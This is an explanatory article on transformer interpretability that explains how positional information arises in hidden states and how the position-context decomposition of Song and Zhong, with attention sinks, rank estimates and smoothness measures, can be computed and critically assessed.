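# Separating position from context in the hidden states of transformers

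## What is a hidden state, and how does position get into it?

A transformer is a neural network that treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, called a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models still use some form of it. Each token's vector changes from layer to layer of the network, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

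A hidden state has to reflect at least the text and the token's place in it. "The man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" contain the same words, and a network with no information about word order could not tell them apart. Researchers who study the inside of transformers have therefore asked how much of a hidden state depends on position, how much on the surrounding text (the context), and whether they can separate the two.

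### One token's path through the network

To process "the man bit the dog", a transformer first looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one trained vector for every token in the vocabulary. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022), for example, used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the vectors in its largest models had 2,048 numbers each. The lookup returns the same vector for "dog" regardless of the word's position or the words around it.

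Each layer then adds something to that vector, in two steps:

$$h^{(\ell+0.5)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(h^{(\ell)}))$$
$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+0.5)} + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(h^{(\ell+0.5)}))$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, FFN is a small feed-forward network, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next operation uses it. Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The 2017 design normalised after each addition, while the form above normalises before it. Normalisation discards most of the information about a vector's length, so later layers mainly receive its direction.

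Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, eight in the original model. A head multiplies each hidden state by three trained matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between "dog" and an earlier token is the inner product of the query of "dog" with the key of that token, divided by a constant. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and another matrix maps the sum back to the size of the hidden state. A token "attends to" another when it gives that token a large weight.

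A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a causal mask keeps each token from attending to later ones. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. The fifth token of a text therefore averages over five value vectors, while the first uses only its own. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words, has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

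The feed-forward network comes second. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that expands it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model), replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies by another matrix to shrink the result. It processes each position separately, using the same weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each candidate next token.

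### Four ways of handling position

Only the mask makes this arithmetic depend on a token's position. If you shuffle the input to a transformer with no mask and no position information, it produces the same output vectors in shuffled order. Haviv and colleagues trained a BERT-style model this way, and it reached a perplexity of 147, against 4.06 for the same model with position information. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options left in a model's prediction, so lower is better.) Designers have dealt with this problem in several ways, four of which matter here.

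The oldest is to add a vector. A learned absolute embedding is a second table, with one trained vector $p_t$ for each position $t$, and the model adds it to the token's embedding $x$ before the first layer:

$$h^{(0)} = x + p_t$$

BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) both learn a table of position vectors during training and add the vector for each position to the token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues preferred fixed vectors made of sines and cosines of different wavelengths, added in the same way, though they found that trained vectors gave nearly identical results. A trained table ends at the longest text used in training, so the model has no vector for any later position.

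ALiBi (attention with linear biases), introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. It leaves the embedding unchanged. The penalty per token of distance differs between heads, and with eight heads it ranges from 1/2 to 1/256. At 1/2, the score of a token ten places back falls by 5, which cuts its weight about 150-fold after the softmax. At 1/256, the score falls by only 0.04, so distance hardly affects the weight.

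Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, also works inside attention. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, grouped the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treated each pair as a hand on a clock face, and turned the hand by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns one radian per position and the slowest little more than a ten-thousandth of that. Write $R_m$ for the rotation that belongs to position $m$. The score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is then

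$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n\, k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

since $R_m^\top$ undoes the turn by $m$ and leaves only the difference. Suppose a pair turns ten degrees per position. A query at position 7 and a key at position 3 turn by 70 and 30 degrees, a relative turn of 40; at positions 107 and 103 the angles are 1,070 and 1,030 degrees, and the relative turn is 40 again. The identity holds for a given $q$ and $k$. These come from hidden states, and if the hidden states already vary with position, so will the score.

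The last option is to use no explicit position encoding, which *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) calls NoPE. In its tests on reasoning and mathematics, NoPE models performed better on texts longer than those in training than models with ALiBi, RoPE or absolute embeddings did. On ordinary text, leaving out position encoding hurts performance only slightly as long as the causal mask is there. In models of 1.3 billion parameters, Haviv and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.10 without position encoding, 13.05 with learned embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compares a NoPE model of 1.1 billion parameters with TinyLlama, a RoPE model, and finds similar performance up to the training length of 2,048 tokens, though the models in both studies are small by current standards.

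Of the four schemes, only the learned absolute embedding adds a position vector to the hidden state at the input. ALiBi changes the attention scores and RoPE changes the queries and keys, but neither changes the values, which are what attention writes into the residual stream. In an ALiBi, RoPE or NoPE model, "dog" at position 5 and "dog" at position 500 enter the first layer as the same vector. If their hidden states later differ in a way that tracks position, the layers have produced the difference. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask makes this possible. RoPE matters most in practice because it has become the dominant choice in open-source language models, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri note in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026).

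### The first token is a special case

Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head must always attend to some token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that excess attention goes to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and named them attention sinks. They reasoned that the first tokens are visible to all later ones, which makes them the easiest to train as sinks. In one test, they ran Meta's Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book, keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, and perplexity rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks.

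In many models, the first token is always a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) that the software adds to every text. Llama and Mistral models have one, but Qwen and Pythia models do not. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of all attention went to BOS for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They interpret this as a way of switching heads off. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. Attending to BOS changes the hidden state very little because the value vector of BOS is very short. The first token's hidden state, by contrast, is very long. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key is short, like its value vector, and its high attention scores come from the small angle between that key and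 the queries of later tokens.

The attention sink is tied to the BOS token in some models and to the first position in others. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 93.7% with BOS and 89.4% without, with practically no difference from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B, removing BOS cut the share from 87.5% to 1.9%. Barbero and colleagues produced both outcomes in small models by changing the training. A model trained with BOS always in first place lost its sink when they removed the token, and its predictions collapsed. A model trained without BOS fixed in that place formed a sink on whichever token came first.

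Moving BOS also gives mixed results. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token and found sinks in both places. Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS eight places along in Llama-3.2-1B; the strongest head then gave it an average weight of 0.92, and the first position still received 0.59. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon word, the first position's weight fell below 0.05, and they concluded that the sink is tied to the token. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own 0.59, or with the 79% of heads that Peng and colleagues counted in the same model without BOS. The two groups used different measures and replacement tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

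The first token attends only to itself, so if a model starts every text with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, that token's hidden state at each layer is the same for every text. Averaging over texts therefore can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being BOS.

### Four tools for looking at many vectors

Nobody can draw a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the research on hidden states relies on a few standard summaries instead.

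The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For the two hands of a clock, the cosine is 1 when they overlap, 0 at three o'clock and −1 at six. In high dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle. With 2,048 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.02 in size, so a value of 0.3 is a marked resemblance.

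A Gram matrix is a table of the inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set, or of their cosines if the vectors are first scaled to length one. It is laid out like the mileage chart in a road atlas, with similarity in place of distance. Four clock hands set 30 degrees apart give 1 on the diagonal, 0.87 for neighbours, 0.5 for hands two steps apart and 0 for the outermost pair. Vectors along a smooth curve produce this kind of table, with values that decrease steadily away from the diagonal, while vectors that fall into groups produce square blocks.

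Singular values describe the shape of a cloud of vectors. To calculate the largest, we project every vector onto the direction in which the cloud extends furthest from the origin, then take the square root of the sum of the squared projections. For the next, we do the same with the direction of greatest extent at right angles to the first, and so on. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large singular value, a flat plate has two, and a ball has all of them equal. If a few singular values are large and the rest are tiny, the cloud occupies only a few of its 2,048 dimensions.

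Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same directions to make a picture. It subtracts the average from all vectors, finds the directions of greatest spread, and plots each vector by its coordinates along the first two or three. The plot can mislead, because vectors that are far apart along the omitted directions may land on the same spot. A single very long vector, such as the hidden state of the first token, can also determine the first direction on its own and leave the other vectors crowded together in the plot.

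### Can one vector be split into "where" and "what"?

GPT-2's hidden state at the input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so anyone with the table of position vectors can separate the two by subtraction. After one layer, the hidden state may no longer be a sum of a token part and a position part, because attention has mixed in the values of other tokens, and the softmax, the normalisation and the activation function are all nonlinear. A RoPE model doesn't add a position vector at the input, so there is none to subtract.

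*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) proposed a method that needs no table of position embeddings. The method averages the hidden states at one position over many texts and treats the result as the contribution of position. One can compute this average at any layer of any transformer, but it takes further measurement to tell whether the average is a real component of the hidden state, which the network keeps separate from content and uses.

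## How is a hidden state split into position and context?

Song and Zhong (2023) run many texts of the same length through a model and arrange the hidden states of one layer in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each position. The column averages estimate what each position contributes, and the row averages estimate what each text contributes.

### The formula

Write $h_{c,t}$ for the hidden state of text (or context) $c$ at position $t$, in a table of $C$ texts and $T$ positions. The method expresses it as a sum of four vectors:

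$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average of the whole table. The positional part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average of column $t$ minus the global mean, so it is the same for every text. The context mean $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average of row $c$ minus the global mean, so it is the same at every position in that text. The residual term is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the other three terms. Each layer has its own table and so its own four terms.

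The residual term is defined as whatever the other terms leave over, so the equation holds for any table of vectors, even random numbers. Researchers can learn about transformers from it only by measuring the terms and finding, for example, that the positional parts are large.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used a version with two terms:

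$$h_{c,t} = p_t + r_{c,t}, \qquad p_t = \mu + \text{pos}_t, \qquad r_{c,t} = \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

The positional vector $p_t$ is the mean of column $t$, and $r_{c,t}$ is the contextual remainder. Dong and colleagues call the remainder the "semantic vector", though it contains anything that varies between texts, whether or not it relates to meaning. They also split queries, keys and values in the same way.

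The effect of deleting the positional term depends on whether that term includes the global mean. In a version of TinyLlama with RoPE, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the first four tokens' vectors inside attention. Perplexity rose from 6.06 to 12.28 when they removed the full positional vectors, which include the global mean, and to above 1,000 when they left the mean in place and removed only the rest.

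### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have three numbers each, and we have two texts of three tokens.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Context mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (0, 2, 4) | (0, −1, 4) | (3, 2, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Text B | (−2, 2, −2) | (2, −1, −2) | (3, 2, −2) | (0, 0, −3) |
| Positional part | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | |

The six vectors average to (1, 1, 1), which is the global mean. The first column averages to (−1, 2, 1), and subtracting the global mean gives the positional part (−2, 1, 0). Text A averages to (1, 1, 4), so its context mean is (0, 0, 3). The residual term of text A at position 1 is then

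$$(0,2,4) - (1,1,1) - (-2,1,0) - (0,0,3) = (1,0,0)$$

Text A's residual terms at the other two positions are (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Text B's are (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). In the two-term version, text A's first hidden state is (−1, 2, 1) + (1, 0, 3).

In this table, the second number depends only on the position and the third only on the text. The first number depends mostly on position, but at positions 1 and 2 the texts deviate from the column average in opposite directions. No sum of a position effect and a text effect can reproduce this pattern, so it goes into the residual term.

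### Why the squared lengths add up

After we subtract the global mean, the six hidden states have squared lengths of 11, 14, 14, 19, 14 and 14, which add up to 86. The positional parts have squared lengths of 5, 4 and 5, and each occurs in two texts, which makes 28. The context means have a squared length of 9 and each occurs at three positions, which makes 54. The four non-zero residual terms contribute 4, and 28 + 54 + 4 = 86. The general rule is

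$$\sum_{c,t}\|h_{c,t}-\mu\|^2 = C\sum_t\|\text{pos}_t\|^2 + T\sum_c\|\text{ctx}_c\|^2 + \sum_{c,t}\|\text{resid}_{c,t}\|^2$$

The squared length of a sum of three vectors equals their three squared lengths plus twice the inner product of each pair. Added up over the whole table, these inner products cancel. The positional parts are deviations from an average, so they sum to zero over positions, and the context means sum to zero over texts for the same reason. Hence

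$$\sum_{c,t} \text{pos}_t \cdot \text{ctx}_c = \Big(\sum_t \text{pos}_t\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_c \text{ctx}_c\Big) = 0$$

The residual terms sum to zero along every row and down every column, which takes care of the other two pairs.

The inner products between different parts only have to add up to zero, so a single one can be large. At position 1, the residual terms have inner products of −2 (text A) and +2 (text B) with the positional part. The positional parts in the example are orthogonal to the context means only because the texts differ in a coordinate where the positional parts are zero. If we change the context means to (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0) and nothing else, the cosine between the first positional part and the context mean becomes −0.89 for text A and +0.89 for text B. The squared lengths still add up as 28 + 54 + 4. So if the positional parts and context means in a real model are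 nearly orthogonal, the averaging is not the reason.

Position could still affect the content remainder after the split, for example by changing its spread. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the split to image models, whose tokens are patches of a picture, and calls the remainder orthogonal to position "by construction". Its formula supports this only as an average over images and positions. The paper also reports that a linear classifier, trained using 5,000 images, did no better than chance at recovering each patch's position from the remainder. If the position averages come from the same images, subtracting them guarantees that result. The remainder then averages to zero at every position, so the best weights for a classifier fitted by logistic regression, as this one was, are all zero.

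The identity also requires a balanced table, in which every text has a hidden state at every position. Suppose text B ends after two tokens. The average at position 3 then includes only text A, so the positional part there becomes (2.4, 1.2, 2.4). The third number, which previously depended only on the text, is now part of "position". The squared lengths total 69.2, but the positional parts and context means alone come to 73.9. When texts have unequal lengths, the positional parts at late positions include whatever distinguishes long texts from short ones, so researchers cut texts to equal length first.

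### The link to analysis of variance

Statisticians call this kind of split a two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. An agronomist might grow a crop under every combination of fertiliser and watering, then split the yields into an overall average, an effect of fertiliser, an effect of watering and an interaction between them. Song and Zhong point out that their formula has the same form, with position and context as the factors and a vector in place of the yield. Neuroscientists split brain recordings in a similar way. For example, *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* splits neural activity into effects of time, gesture and hand, plus their interactions.

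ANOVA also limits how many independent directions each term can span. Six vectors span at most five directions after we subtract their mean. In a three-by-two table like the one above, the three positional parts sum to zero and can span two directions, the two context means sum to zero and can span one, and the residual terms can span the remaining two. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) splits a three-by-two table of embeddings into these subspaces, with variables and their values as the factors.

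The analogy has limits. An agronomist can estimate random variation by giving several plots the same treatment and comparing them. A transformer given the same text twice produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so its residual term contains the effect of the particular token at that position and of that token's relation to its neighbours, rather than measurement noise. Song and Zhong found this term "not negligible" but did not study it thoroughly. One could treat the current token as a separate factor. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) does this in its experiments on models that infer a task from the context, and finds that the task and the current token together account for most of the variance late in the context.

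Only the arithmetic of ANOVA carries over to hidden states. Its significance tests don't, because they usually assume independent residual terms, and neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent.

### The procedure

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model that uses ALiBi. They took the first 10,000 entries of a dataset of web pages, Wikipedia articles or computer code, split the text into sequences of 512 tokens, and recorded the hidden states at every layer. Their main table uses 6,400 sequences. Computing the positional parts takes little memory, because the computer can add each hidden state to a running total for its position and then discard it.

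Song and Zhong give two reasons for using a window of 512 tokens. For BERT, BLOOM and GPT-2, they say it matches the longest input used in training, and for Llama 2 they chose it to save computing power. The first reason does not fit GPT-2, because Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran GPT-2 Large on its maximum of 1,024 tokens. Song and Zhong's averages therefore cover only the first half of the positions GPT-2 can handle.

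A longer window would change the positional parts, because they are relative to the mean of the window. It would not change the column averages at the first 512 positions of GPT-2, because the causal mask hides later tokens. In the worked example, the cosine between the first two positional parts is −0.45. Dropping position 3 leaves the positional vectors (−1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 1) the same but changes the global mean to (0, 0.5, 1). The two positional parts become (−1, 1.5, 0) and (1, −1.5, 0), and their cosine becomes −1. Cosines between positional parts are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same window.

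Song and Zhong left out the first token because the attention sink there distorts the plots. The model still has to process it, since removing it from the input would only put another token first. Ning and colleagues had the same trouble because of the length of the first token's hidden state. If one vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 511 in a window, it makes up 95% of the sum of squared lengths. They either dropped the first token or scaled every hidden state to length one before averaging. Scaling keeps the first token in the analysis, but the result is an average of directions, and the four terms no longer add up to the original hidden state. Dong and colleagues kept the first tokens, whose influence on later positions was one of their main findings.

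Song and Zhong also set aside the final layer, where they found that the positional part was small. Their explanation is that position is no longer needed there because the model uses these hidden states directly to predict tokens. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They still included the final layer in at least some of their averages. On web text, they report that the size of GPT-2's positional parts relative to all centred hidden states averages 0.84, which matches their layer-by-layer figures only if the final layer is included. Without it, the average would be 0.90.

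### How precise is the average?

Consider one position $t$. Different texts have different hidden states there, which scatter around a true average, and we can call the typical length of a deviation $\sigma$. The error of the estimated average is the sum of $C$ deviations divided by $C$. If the texts are independent, the inner products between their deviations are zero on average, so the expected squared length of the sum is $C\sigma^2$. Dividing by $C^2$ gives $\sigma^2/C$, and the typical error is

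$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{C}}$$

The error is about the spread divided by the square root of the number of texts. With 6,400 texts, it is about 1/80 of the spread, and with the 32,000 samples Dong and colleagues used, it is about 1/179. Ning and colleagues used 128 texts for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA, which gives errors of about 1/11 and 1/8 of the spread at a single layer.

For the positional part, the spread that counts is smaller than it first appears. In a balanced table, we can rewrite the definition as

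$$\text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \big(h_{c,t} - \bar h_c\big)$$

where $\bar h_c$ is the average of text $c$ over its positions. Anything that shifts a whole text by the same amount drops out. In the worked example, the third number differs by 6 between the texts, and none of that difference gets into the positional parts. The relevant $\sigma$ is therefore how much a text's hidden state at position $t$ varies around the text's own average.

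Whether an error of 1/80 of the spread is small enough depends on the length of the positional part. If the positional part is as long as the spread, the error is about 1% of its length, but if it is only a twentieth as long, the error is 25%. A simple check is to compute the positional parts separately from two halves of the texts and see how well they agree.

Sequences cut from the same document share a topic and a style, so each adds less information than one from a new document would. If sequences come in groups of four per document and the deviations within a group correlate at 0.4, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and 6,400 sequences are worth about 2,900 independent ones. Song and Zhong collected at least a million tokens per dataset so that sequences would not overlap. But a million tokens fill fewer than 2,000 separate windows of 512 tokens, and 6,400 windows need about 3.3 million.

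With few texts, sampling error can look like a position effect. In the worked example, the positional parts make up 28/86, or 33%, of the total. Six random vectors with no position effect would give 40% on average, because position accounts for two of the five directions. With 6,400 texts, chance alone would produce a share of less than 0.02%.

### Which texts, and which average?

Researchers can average hidden states over natural text or random tokens. With natural text, the model does what it was trained to do, but the kinds of words in a text may change from beginning to end, and averaging can't separate that change from an effect of position. With random tokens, every position has the same mix of tokens by design, so a difference between the averages at different positions must come from how the model processes the sequence. But gibberish may put the model in an unusual state. Song and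 Zhong tried random tokens with BLOOM and found positional parts with a similar structure. Running both makes sense because agreement would rule out word choice as the main cause of the differences between positions.

Where the windows start makes a similar difference. If every window starts at the beginning of a document, the averages for early positions reflect titles and first sentences. Windows that start at random places spread openings and endings over all positions, provided the documents are long enough. In a document of 5,000 tokens, the range of tokens that a random window of 512 can put at position 1 overlaps by 89% with the range it can put at position 512. In a document of 600 tokens, the two ranges don't overlap, and random starts barely help. Document starts are the better sample for describing how a model treats real documents from the first word on, but the averages then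 include the effect of openings.

Another choice is whether to rescale the coordinates. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits hidden states into effects of individual words and of word classes. It first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, because a few coordinates with very large values would otherwise dominate. The squared lengths still add up after rescaling, since the identity holds for each coordinate separately, but the shares can change a lot. In the worked example, rescaling raises position's share of the total from 33% to 60% and lowers context's from 63% to 33%. Both sets of shares are correct, so the percentage of a hidden state attributed to position means little unless the scale is also given.

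One could also fit a smooth curve through all the hidden states as a function of position, instead of averaging each position separately. A curve made of ten basis functions (fixed wave shapes, for example) requires estimating ten vectors instead of 512. If the deviations at different positions were independent, the typical error would be about seven times smaller, and 125 texts would give the same accuracy as plain averaging over 6,400. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens are related. The drawback is that the fit assumes smoothness, which is one of the things researchers want to test. It would blur a jump after the first few tokens, and it would produce a smooth curve even for a model whose positional parts change abruptly, such as a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition. Song and Zhong used plain averages, as did Dong and colleagues, so any smoothness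 they found did not come from the fitting method.

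## What shape does the positional part trace?

In GPT-2, the positional parts trace a spiral. Song and Zhong found this in 2023 by plotting the positional parts along their first two principal components, with one point per position. Successive points lie close together and form a continuous curve.

Song and Zhong also computed the Gram matrix of the positional parts, which uses every dimension, unlike the plot. Its entries change smoothly with the distance between positions. For example, the positional part at position 200 is almost as similar to the one at position 201 as it is to itself.

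Such a table has negative entries for any model with a positional part, however small. The positional parts sum to zero over the window, so the inner products of any one of them with all of them, itself included, also sum to zero. Its inner product with itself is positive, so some of the others must be negative. A negative cosine between an early and a late position means that their positional parts lie on opposite sides of the window's average.

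### How smooth is the curve?

The discrete cosine transform puts a number on smoothness. It rewrites a list of values as a sum of cosine waves of increasing frequency, much as a sound engineer splits a recording into bass and treble. For values $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the amplitude of wave $k$ is, up to a constant,

$$a_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{T}\Big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

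The first wave ($k=0$) is a flat line. The second completes half a cycle over the window, the third a full cycle, and the tenth four and a half cycles. With suitable scaling, the squared amplitudes sum to the same total as the squared values. This total is called the energy. Values that change gradually have nearly all their energy in the slowest waves. For 512 unrelated vectors, the ten slowest waves would hold about 2% of the energy or less.

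Song and Zhong found that the first three waves contain 95.4% of the energy in GPT-2's positional parts, and the first ten contain 99.7%. In a window of 512 tokens, the tenth wave takes 114 tokens to complete a cycle, so almost nothing in the positional parts varies faster than that.

These figures describe the overall shape of the curve, but the model may also use details that barely affect that shape. Energy is squared amplitude, so 0.3% of the energy corresponds to about 5% of the amplitude. A later layer could amplify a difference of that size to tell neighbouring positions apart.

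### Comparison with the 2017 sinusoids

The fixed position vectors of Vaswani and colleagues are smooth by design. Each consists of pairs of numbers, a sine and a cosine at the same frequency:

$$p_t = (\sin \omega_0 t,\ \cos \omega_0 t,\ \sin \omega_1 t,\ \cos \omega_1 t,\ \dots), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector. As $t$ increases, each pair moves around a circle at its own speed. The fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in roughly 60,000. The inner product of two position vectors is

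$$p_s \cdot p_t = \sum_i \cos\big(\omega_i (s-t)\big)$$

because $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$. It depends only on the distance between the positions, so every diagonal of the Gram matrix is constant. For vectors of 512 numbers, the cosine is 0.97 for neighbouring positions, 0.68 at a distance of 10, 0.44 at 100 and 0.26 at 500.

Training produced a smooth curve in GPT-2, although its designers imposed no such formula and each position could have had an arbitrary vector, as long as the vectors differed. Ning and colleagues note from earlier work that GPT-2's input table of position vectors is itself a helix, so the model starts with a smooth curve.

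GPT-2's learned curve is slower than the fixed curve of the 2017 design. With vectors of 512 numbers, about 80 of the fixed design's 256 sine and cosine pairs complete a circle in less than 114 tokens. They are faster than the tenth cosine wave, and GPT-2's positional parts hardly use that range. All the fixed pairs have the same amplitude, whereas GPT-2's energy is concentrated in a few slow waves, so a two-dimensional spiral can represent its curve fairly well.

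### Does the smoothness survive unfamiliar text?

If the smooth curve came from the way ordinary prose develops from beginning to end, it should weaken on other kinds of input. Song and Zhong measured the low-frequency share again on data unlike the models' usual text. On computer code, the share was 99.5% for GPT-2 and 70.2% for BERT. BERT's share is far above what unrelated vectors would give, but it leaves almost a third of the energy at higher frequencies. On sequences of random tokens, BLOOM's share was 95.6%.

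GPT-2's result is the least surprising of these because the model adds the same position vectors to every text, so its positional part at the input hardly depends on the text. The test is informative only about the later layers, where attention and the feed-forward networks could have distorted the curve.

The BLOOM result is the strongest evidence that the network itself produces the smoothness, because BLOOM adds no position vectors at the input and random tokens rule out word choice as the source of the curve. BERT is the exception. It also has learned position vectors at the input, so its lower share suggests that the shape of the positional part in later layers can depend considerably on the input tokens.

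### How many directions does the curve need?

The 512 positional parts could span up to 511 independent directions, but they concentrate in far fewer. Song and Zhong estimated the number in each layer, and the average across layers was about 11 for GPT-2, 12.5 for BERT and 10 for BLOOM.

These are estimates because sampling error gives every direction in a measured table at least a tiny singular value, which makes the ordinary rank, the count of non-zero singular values, useless. Song and Zhong therefore used the method from *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020), which was designed for a table that is the sum of a signal with few directions and a large amount of noise. The method keeps the singular values above a threshold, which it chooses to minimize the squared error of the table rebuilt from the corresponding directions. The number of directions kept is the estimated rank.

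That number can differ from the true one even when all the assumptions hold. Donoho and colleagues built a 500-by-500 test table from noise plus a signal with singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best reconstruction used only three of the signal's four directions, because the fourth would have added more noise than signal. Their method found the right threshold and therefore returned three.

Song and Zhong also report the stable rank, which is much lower, at about 1.9 for GPT-2. If the singular values are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

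$$\text{sr} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes the stable rank as a measure of collinearity, or how nearly the vectors lie along one line. It falls between 1 and the ordinary rank, and its reciprocal is the share of the energy in the strongest direction. GPT-2's positional parts have a stable rank of 1.9, so one direction holds about 53% of their energy.

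The estimated rank counts every direction above the threshold equally, while the stable rank weights each direction by its energy, so the two can differ greatly. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of singular values that halve at each step: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A table of this kind can have any rank, even 1,000, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. GPT-2's estimated rank of 11 and stable rank of 1.9 are compatible for the same reason. Singular values of 10 and 8.5 followed by nine of 1.4 would produce both numbers, with the first two directions holding 91% of the energy.

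A stable rank near 2 does not guarantee that a two-dimensional plot is faithful. One singular value of 10 followed by ninety of 1 also gives a stable rank of 1.9, but the first two directions then hold only 53% of the energy. For GPT-2, the low-frequency shares make a faithful plot more plausible, because a curve made almost entirely of a few slow waves cannot spread much energy over ninety directions.

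The stable rank is also very sensitive to a single long vector. Suppose 511 vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to each other. Adding one vector of length 100 at right angles to the rest lowers the stable rank from 511 to 1.05. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that removing a column from a table can raise its stable rank, though it can never raise its ordinary rank. If a study keeps the first token, a stable rank near 1 may therefore reflect only the length of that token's hidden state. Song and Zhong left the first token out, so their figure avoids this problem.

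### Layer 0 as a null case

The rank estimates seem to show that position occupies a small, well-defined part of the hidden state. BLOOM and Llama 2 provide a check because neither adds position vectors at the input. Their true positional part at layer 0, before any attention, is therefore zero, apart from any tendency of certain words to appear at certain places in the window. An estimator that detects positional structure should return a rank of about zero there.

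In Song and Zhong's layer-by-layer tables, the estimated rank at layer 0 is between 6 and 8 for these two models. BLOOM's estimated rank averages about 10 across layers, so most of it could arise without any positional structure. A low rank estimate is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The same tables contain a better measure, the relative norm, which divides the largest singular value of the positional parts by that of all the centred hidden states. For BLOOM at layer 0, it is 0.012 to 0.013. Averages over 6,400 texts have an error of about 1/80 of the spread, so sampling error alone would give a relative norm of about 0.0125. The measured value is therefore consistent with BLOOM's embeddings containing no position at all. A real effect would combine with the error roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so even at 0.013 it could contribute no more than about 0.004. This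 comparison is inferred from the published tables and is not a test that Song and Zhong ran. It is also approximate, because it treats the tokens as independent. But the two models differ clearly, since GPT-2's average relative norm of 0.84 is 67 times the value expected from sampling error.

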